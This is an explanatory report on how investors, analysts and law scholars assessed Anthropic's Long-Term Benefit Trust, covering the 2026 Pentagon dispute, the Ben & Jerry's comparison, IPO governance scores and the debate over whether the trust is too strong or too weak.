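Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic made provisions for it to end or pass to another holder. According to KSL, the filing says these provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder had no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, though these rules give them wide discretion.

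## What investors and governance specialists have said

Anthropic's investors have said very little in public about the trust. Most published opinions come from law professors, analysts and journalists, who mostly have far less money at stake. The best evidence of what investors wanted came in March 2026, when several of them tried to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### 2023 to 2025: little comment from investors

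The lawyers who drafted the trust for Anthropic were the first to argue that investors could accept it. In October 2023, three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Morley and colleagues described the supermajority provision as a safeguard for stockholders.

No major investor in Anthropic appears to have criticized the trust publicly in the two years after the dismissal. The dismissal had given them an obvious reason to, because OpenAI's directors, like Anthropic's trustees, chose their own successors and did not answer to investors, and they had come close to destroying the value of OpenAI's business. Zach Stein-Perlman recalled Anthropic saying that some investors disliked the trust, but he did not name them.

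Investors' silence is weak evidence of approval. An investor who publicly criticizes a company's governance risks lowering the value of its own shares and being left out of the next funding round. Large investors could also raise objections privately.

In December 2023 Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, wrote of OpenAI that even creative governance would "struggle to tame the profit motive", because the company needed so much cash from investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, quotes this passage as an example of the usual criticism of such structures. By Tallarita's reasoning, Anthropic's investors had little to fear from the trust, because the company would keep needing their money.

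### March 2026: the dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened to stop military contractors from using Claude. Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026) reports that emails later released by a court show the two sides were fighting over guardrails, the limits on what the models may be used for. Anthropic was holding to a principle at some commercial cost, which gave its investors a reason to intervene.

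Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described investors rushing to limit the damage from the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Dario Amodei discussed the dispute with major investors, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source told Reuters that they were also looking for solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Their main aim was to avoid a ban covering every Pentagon contractor.

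Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic's largest backers did not defend it in public. Fortune (2026), citing Albergotti's reporting, said that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Amazon sells cloud computing to the US military, so it had business to protect. However, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the designation.

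Fortune reported that some investors disliked Amodei's hard line, but that opinions varied on how much harm the dispute could do. The government contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue that February. Losing customers who also worked for the Pentagon could have cost Anthropic much more.

This is a rare direct observation of investor pressure, and the pressure did not depend on votes. The preferred investors had elected one of the six serving directors. Amazon had no vote, yet Fortune expected the largest investors, including Amazon, to have more influence than the roughly 270 others. There is no sign that anyone tried to organize a stockholder vote against the trust.

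Anthropic kept fighting the designation despite the pressure. In October it asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Investors also kept funding the company. Amazon bought another $5 billion of stock in April, and Lightspeed took part in the Series H in May.

The episode is more informative about Amodei than about the trust, because he had taken the position himself and the trustees have no known part in it. A board with an investor majority could have ordered him to settle, but Anthropic's investors had to persuade him and could not be sure that the other directors would help.

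A supplier with stock but no votes can also affect the company from outside. In June the Trump administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, named Amazon as the source of the tip. Amazon may have acted out of concern about security. Anthropic shut off access to both models, a step no investor could have forced through a stockholder vote.

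### May 2026: the Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, published a detailed assessment of the trust in May 2026. They call people in the trustees' position "self-appointed mission guardians". They found only three companies where such guardians could override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

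Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing personally by pursuing the mission and face pressure from founders, employees who own stock, and investors whose money the company needs. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much and end up harming both the investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel.

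Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, according to Gioino, though a company that size may lose value for many reasons. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream, which the directors had been trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman got his job back and all but one of the original directors left.

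Two failures are a small sample, and the OpenAI case is debatable because nobody knows how safe the company would have been without Altman. But both cases show that a long quiet period is poor evidence of how guardians will behave later. In 2020, after twenty years without a public conflict, an investor in Unilever could have wrongly concluded that the independent directors were harmless.

Fried and Reiter reject a comparison that the trust's supporters might make with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, successful companies controlled by a trust and a foundation, respectively. The Hershey Trust needs the chocolate company's profits to pay for a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs income for medical research, so both benefit when stockholders do. Anthropic's trust receives no share of Anthropic's profits.

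Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust. They noted that the trust's purposes include stockholders' returns, so its trustees never have to ignore profit. They doubted that investors would remove the trustees when humanity was truly at risk, since the investors would share the danger and fear public anger. That reasoning holds only if everyone can recognize such a moment. Directors would more likely act on disputed test results, and investors who stood to lose money from a delay would have a reason to trust the more reassuring ones.

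Fried told Gioino that the trust has drawbacks even when it works, because managers and investors must also persuade the trust or its directors. He said this can "throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business.

If Mowshowitz is right that only founders and employees can now overrule the trust, the listing undercut the paper's main reassurance to investors. Public stockholders would then depend on guardians they cannot remove, which Fried and Reiter consider risky.

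### June 2026: how analysts allowed for governance

In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, Axios suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Axios thought this more likely if the company's legal duties attracted attention again, as they arguably had during the Pentagon dispute. It did not estimate the size of the discount. Its concern was the company's duty to balance interests, which Anthropic would have even without the trust.

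A week later PitchBook, which sells data on private companies to investors, published *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026). It gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for "governance optionality", which counted for 20% of an overall quality score of 8.2. Rolfes expected the governance score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 appeared, the widest range of any of his five categories.

The score mostly reflects how simple and predictable the company's structure was ahead of a listing, and does not measure how well the trustees would protect the public. Rolfes credited Anthropic with being a single corporate entity, unlike OpenAI. He listed three unknowns: whether a "conversion" was complete, whether the Amodeis would get founder control through a second class of stock, and whether the trust would keep its status. The first is puzzling, because Anthropic's certificate had named a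 public benefit since 2021. He warned that unclear answers could lengthen the SEC's review by 60 to 90 days.

Even the worst outcome, a fall from 8.0 to 5.5 at a weight of 20%, would take only half a point off the overall score. That would leave it at 7.7, compared with the 4.8 that Rolfes gave OpenAI. His estimates of Anthropic's value, from $180 billion in the worst case to $1.65 trillion in the best, depended on revenue and profit margins. He attached no dollar figure to governance.

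Anthropic later confirmed in its S-1 that the trust would keep its seats and that all seven founders would share control. Rolfes had not said whether founder control would raise or lower the score, so the filing alone is not enough to place Anthropic within the range.

### September to November 2026: warnings to public investors

In its September report on the draft prospectus, Reuters concluded that buyers of Class A stock might have little practical influence. The report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, quoted Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of those shares. As an example of revenue it had already passed up, Anthropic said it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

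In an October article that Bilanz published in German, Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal contrasted the secrecy around the trust with Anthropic's pitch to potential investors, which stressed soaring revenue and fast-improving technology. Buyers in the public offering, however, could read the trust agreement before they invested.

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when trading opened, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Investors' enthusiasm suggests that few of them saw the trust structure as a reason to stay away.

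Tallarita discussed the subject again on November 10 in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, an interview by Frazier (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In earlier work with the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk, Tallarita had argued that directors favor shareholders partly because shareholders appoint them. That objection applies less to Anthropic, where outside stockholders appoint none of the directors. His warning about capital is harder to answer, because Anthropic will probably need investors again to meet its spending commitments.

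### Do companies with unequal votes perform better?

Lichtenberg reported figures that could reassure buyers, compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

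The gap in returns does not show that unequal votes cause higher returns. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the best companies may be the most likely to have them. Suppose five excellent companies go public and will beat comparable stocks by 26 points, while five mediocre ones will trail by 9, whatever their voting rules. If only the excellent companies have unequal votes, those with unequal votes will have higher returns even though the voting rules had no effect.

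| | Unequal votes | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent companies (+26 points) | 4 | 1 |
| Mediocre companies (−9 points) | 1 | 4 |
| **Average result** | **+19 points** | **−2 points** |

These invented companies reproduce almost all of the gap, even though votes have no effect on them. A few enormous successes could also raise the average for companies with unequal votes, even if the typical one did no better than its rivals.

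Investors' distrust could also produce high returns. If worried buyers pay only $90 for a share that would sell for $100 with equal votes, and the founders then behave well, the price may rise to $100, earning the buyers 11%. Almost none of these companies had anything like Anthropic's trust, so the figures provide very little evidence about it.

### Why investors might accept so little control

Growth is probably the main reason. When revenue grows several-fold in a year, a buyer who is right about the business can make a fortune despite bad governance, and Rolfes's estimates reflect that priority. But investors would most want control if growth stopped and they disagreed with the board about how to respond, and by then they could not vote themselves more power.

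Investors may also trust the founders because they own so much stock. Dario Amodei's pay of nearly $18 million in 2025 consisted largely of stock and options, so he gains when the share price rises. Reuters answered this argument with the example of Meta, where founder Mark Zuckerberg's large stake did not prevent an expensive mistake. Meta resisted shareholder activists for years over children's safety and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to the full text of the report republished by the news site Ya Libnan. Anthropic, however, spreads its founders' power among seven people, so it depends less on one person's judgment.

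Other buyers may expect the trust to leave the business alone. It isn't known to have changed a decision, and Fried expected trustees to back down if investors strongly objected. But the Ben & Jerry's case is a warning against relying on that record, and Fried's prediction assumed that investors could remove the trustees.

Some buyers hardly consider governance. Axios expected most institutional investors to buy the large AI companies as a group, much as an index fund does, so their purchases would not be an endorsement of the trust.

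### Too powerful or too weak?

The two main objections to the trust are opposites. Investors' advocates worry about insiders who answer to nobody, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", while safety advocates worry that the trustees will give in whenever safety becomes expensive.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of both management and investors, which it stressed again when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026. This addresses safety advocates' concern about financial motives but not the concern of investors, who object because the trustees are independent of them.

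Safety advocates grew more concerned when Anthropic loosened its own rules in 2026. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies for the sake of safety, criticized Anthropic for dropping earlier promises to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the criticism and a long reply from Amodei, who defended the change as necessary flexibility. He listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of its Mythos model and the Pentagon dispute.

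Amodei owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but some of the sacrifices he lists were real. They are evidence about the executives rather than the trustees, who are not known to have demanded any of them or to have objected when the company relaxed its promises.

Amodei also argued that a responsible company at the forefront can raise standards across the industry. Fried and Reiter are less hopeful about what guardians at one or two companies can achieve. If Anthropic gives up a profitable but dangerous product, they expect companies without guardians to rush to sell it. A stronger trust would not prevent that, and would make the sacrifice more expensive for Anthropic's investors.

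Most changes that would satisfy one group of critics would therefore alarm the other. Letting stockholders dismiss the trustees by a simple majority would better protect investors from an unreasonable decision, but it would make the trustees less likely to block a dangerous but profitable release. If nobody could dismiss the trustees, they could block such a release without losing their positions, but they could also repeat the mistakes of Ben & Jerry's directors.
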